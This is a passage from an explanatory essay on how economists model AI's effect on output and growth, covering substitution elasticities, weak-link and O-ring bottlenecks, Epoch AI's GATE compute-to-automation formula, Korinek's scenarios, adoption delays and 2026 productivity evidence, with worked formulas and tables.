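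Some of these inputs are out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, in which many firms would have had to pay for their own system. A general language model spreads its development cost over millions of users, and prices for a given level of performance have been falling fast. Genewein and colleagues expect the underlying computing cost of a fixed job to keep falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion job would cost about $250,000 after six years. The 27% came from experiments with early chatbots that helped people work faster, whereas agents can now complete some projects by themselves. The 19.9% is also based on judgments about 2023 models.

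The table changes one input at a time and keeps each earlier change. The new values are illustrations, not estimates.

| Inputs | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| All the affected tasks are profitable to automate | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| The labour saving also doubles, to 54% | 5.7% | 0.6 points |
| The share of affected tasks also doubles, to 40% | 11.5% | 1.1 points |

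The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated about 0.7 points a year. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more to what he leaves out, especially research. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields relied on computing for their discoveries.

The formula does not include training compute, so a forecaster has to decide separately which tasks a model with ten times the compute could do and how much it would save. If models suddenly gained an ability within the ten years, the estimate would rise in proportion to the tasks affected. But the theorem is reliable only for small changes, and reducing the cost of a task to almost nothing is a large change.

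### When tasks depend on each other

For large changes, the result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose all tasks have equal weight, and AI multiplies productivity by a in a share f of them. Output then grows by a factor of

Y = [(1 − f) + f · a^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 1, the output multiplier is a^f, so tenfold productivity in a fifth of tasks multiplies output by 10^0.2, or 1.58. If σ is 0.5, the multiplier is 1/((1 − f) + f/a), and the same improvement multiplies output by only 1.22. As productivity in that fifth grows without limit, output also grows without limit if σ is 1, but approaches only 1.25 times its original level if σ is 0.5.

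With σ at 0.5 and unlimited productivity in the automated tasks, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − f). This assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to the remaining tasks. If they spread evenly across those tasks, output is 1/(1 − f)².

| Share of tasks automated | Output, σ = 0.5, workers stay put | Output, σ = 0.5, workers move | Output, σ = 0.3, workers stay put | Output, σ = 0.3, workers move |
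| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The tasks that still need people limit the early gains from automation and make its last steps much more valuable. In the first column of results, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 11%. Going from 80% to 90% doubles output, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten, because when few tasks remain, automating each one removes a much larger part of what limits production.

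### Weak links in the American economy

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that limit output *weak links*. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they set σ at 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model those estimates are upper limits on σ. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, that share should have risen.

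Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Unlimited productivity in everything software now does would raise output by 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited productivity in cognitive work that earns a third of national income. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 18% if the freed workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, output would rise by about 48% under the same production function.

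The forecasts come from a model in which new ideas improve machines and automation helps produce more ideas. Jones and Tonetti run it at two speeds.

| Assumption about machines | Growth | Longer-run result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They improve as in private business since 1950 | 2.5% a year by 2075 | income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend |
| They improve everywhere as in the computer industry | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | income grows without limit before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

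If 5% of tasks always needed people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, unlimited productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by only 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the 5%.

Compute has no separate role here either. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. If machines improve smoothly, the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so switching adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. If machines suddenly gained a new ability, they could be far cheaper than people from the start, and output would jump immediately, though the tasks that people still do would limit the size of the jump.

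The historical inputs are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each of a long list of tasks. For private business, these estimates imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, that lower limit falls to 0.1 points.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will take time because faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones forecasts this delay despite expecting AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly.

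*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks. But people who agree that bottlenecks matter can still disagree about timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it assumes automation will come much earlier than Jones expects. This corresponds to a higher f in the formula by 2040, and changes in f have the largest effect when f is close to 1.

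### O-ring production

The economist Michael Kremer described a stricter kind of dependence in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his theory, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, so one failure can ruin the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps of a recipe.

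Suppose a product is good only if ten tasks are all done correctly, and people do each one correctly 95% of the time. About 60% of the products are good. If AI does nine of the tasks perfectly, 95% are good. Raising a person's success rate on the last task from 95% to 99% then adds 4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 when people do all ten. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who concluded more generally that automating some steps makes the remaining human ones more valuable.

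Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that workers can concentrate on the tasks AI leaves them and do them better. Their pay can therefore rise while AI takes over part of the job. Measures of job risk that average over tasks will then overstate how many people AI displaces. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if the quality of AI improves smoothly.

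*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for work done as a sequence of steps. An invented example shows why. A job has three steps, which cost $10, $4 and $10 when people do them. AI can do the first and last for $2 each, but each time it hands the job to a person or finishes it, someone has to check its work, which costs $5.

| Who does the steps | Cost if AI's middle step costs $20 | Cost if it costs $9 | Cost if it costs $6 |
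| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do all three | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| AI does the first and last | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| AI does all three, with one check at the end | $29 | $18 | $15 |

The firm saves nothing as the price of using AI for the middle step falls from $20 to $9. Below $9, the firm gives AI that step, even though a person could do it for less, and saves a dollar for each further dollar the price falls. Demirer and colleagues find in their data that AI is indeed more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

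Neither paper derives AI's quality from compute, so a forecaster would have to estimate it from success rates on workplace tasks. If quality rose in steps as compute grew, the dates of adoption would change, but adoption can be sudden even when progress is smooth.

### GATE: from compute to growth

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, covers the whole path from investment in AI to national output and back to investment. It skips loss and benchmark scores, and assumes a direct relation between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do:

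f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for extra computation when the model runs. T is the effective compute needed to automate every task, and f₀ is the share of tasks already automated. The constant Δ, called the *FLOP gap*, is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the start of further automation and its completion. The automated share f stays at f₀ below that range and is 1 above it.

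Each tenfold step within the range automates the same share of tasks, but it does not add the same amount of output. Take f₀ as 10% and Δ as 9, so that each step adds ten percentage points. With σ at 0.5, unlimited productivity in automated tasks and workers who stay put, the simple formula gives:

| Effective compute, relative to the start of the range | Share of tasks automated | Output, relative to the start | Gain from the latest tenfold step |
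| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | |
| 10 | 20% | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1.8 | 20% |
| 10 million | 80% | 4.5 | 50% |
| 100 million | 90% | 9.0 | 100% |

The multiple rises with each step, so this is one way Altman's "super-exponential" value could arise, but it rises slowly at first. In the power law for value and compute, the exponent k is only about 0.05 at the first step in the table and 0.30 at the last.

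The same formula can give no increase in output for the running example. Suppose T is 10^36 FLOP, an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that *GATE* cites. If Δ is 9, further automation begins at 10^27 FLOP, so going from 10^25 to 10^26 automates no additional tasks. If Δ is 11, further automation begins at 10^25 FLOP, and the same step automates another 8% of all tasks and raises output by 10%. Economists have little evidence for choosing between these values of Δ.

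The full model is less extreme than the table because productivity in automated tasks is limited. The number of "digital workers" for a task is the computation available for it divided by the amount the task needs. By default, people can also move freely to tasks that haven't been automated, which weakens the bottlenecks.

*GATE* can use any other relation between compute and automation, and one in which automation jumps in steps would greatly change the timing of growth. If most tasks became possible within a single tenfold increase in compute, output would barely change before that increase and would then rise as fast as firms could build computing capacity. The choice of relation would have less effect on the economy's final state, once every task is automated.

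Several simplifications make its forecasts hard to interpret. It ranks tasks only by how much compute they need, so it treats nursing and accounting as different only in that respect. It leaves out shortages of training data, which could make the automation it forecasts too fast, and AI's effect on research outside computing, which could make the forecast growth too slow.

### Korinek's scenarios

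Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, recommends planning for several scenarios because nobody knows when, or whether, AI will match people at all cognitive work. If it does, and robots soon do the same for physical work, he writes output as

Y = A · F(K, L + M)

A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is the labour of machines. Because L and M are added together, more machines can always make up for a shortage of people. Labour is therefore no longer a weak link, and growth rises because the economy can keep building machines.

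Korinek uses scaling laws to argue that more compute will bring AI closer to this point, but he does not give a formula for the share of tasks automated at each level of compute. In related work with Donghyun Suh, he assumes, as *GATE* does, that more compute lets AI do increasingly complex tasks. Whether AI approaches this point smoothly or suddenly would affect when it gets there and how much time people have to adjust, but not the economy this equation describes.

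Full automation may also take a very long time. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study an economy in which AI learns from the data that production generates in *Data-Driven Automation*. Even when AI eventually does every task, the share left to people shrinks only as a power of time. If that share were 10% after ten years and inversely proportional to time, it would take another 90 years to reach 1%. If automated tasks were unlimited and σ were 0.5, output would rise tenfold over those 90 years, or about 2.6% a year.

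### Delays between ability and use

Firms often take years to use what a technology can already do. AT&T took nearly 90 years to automate telephone switching, although it was rich and well informed and owned most of the network. Switching affected much of the company's other work, and the machines were at first profitable only in large markets.

AI faces similar obstacles. In Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, MIT researchers argue that partial automation is often cheapest, because automating the last part of a task can cost more than it is worth. They found that computer vision was worth adopting only for work that accounts for less than 4% of American labour income. Spreading the cost over more users would raise that share.

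Physical investment also takes time. *GATE* cites evidence that a new chip factory needs about 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and its model sharply raises the cost of expanding computing capacity very quickly. The model's planner can also be unsure whether AI will ever automate the remaining tasks, in which case it invests less at first.

Measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern called the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a firm assigns 5% of its staff to redesign its work around AI for two years. Its sales may fall by about 5% while its payroll stays the same, and the statistics mostly don't count the redesign as output. The benefit appears only once the new system works.

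### Productivity evidence in 2026

Krass cites a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their organisations. These answers are impressions, not measurements of output. If the executives are right, and the other two in ten firms each became 10% more productive, the average gain across firms of equal size would be only 2%.

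The developers' revenue suggests a similar scale. The $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by August is roughly a thousandth of world output. Even if their customers gained ten times what they paid, the total gain would be around 1% of world output. Spread over a few years, a gain of that size would be hard to detect, because productivity growth can easily change by a percentage point from one year to the next for other reasons.

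Slow growth in the statistics is good evidence that AI has not yet relieved most of the economy's bottlenecks. It also counts against any forecast that models already in wide use would have greatly raised national output by now. It is much weaker evidence about how fast the models are improving.

Suppose AI could do 5% of all tasks in 2023. In one case, that share then stops growing. In the other, it doubles every year and reaches 40% in 2026. If firms take three years to put a new ability to use, the statistics for 2026 are the same in both cases. Assuming that σ is 0.5, productivity in those tasks is unlimited and workers don't switch tasks, output in 2026 is 5% higher than it would be without AI. By 2029, it is still 5% higher in the first case but 67% higher in the second.

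Fast growth would also be ambiguous, because building data centres adds to measured output before the chips inside them do any useful work, and firms can become more productive by finally adopting an old model. Comparing firms that adopted the same model at different times would help separate the delay from the model's effect. Comparing firms that had used different models for the same length of time would show more about what a better model adds.
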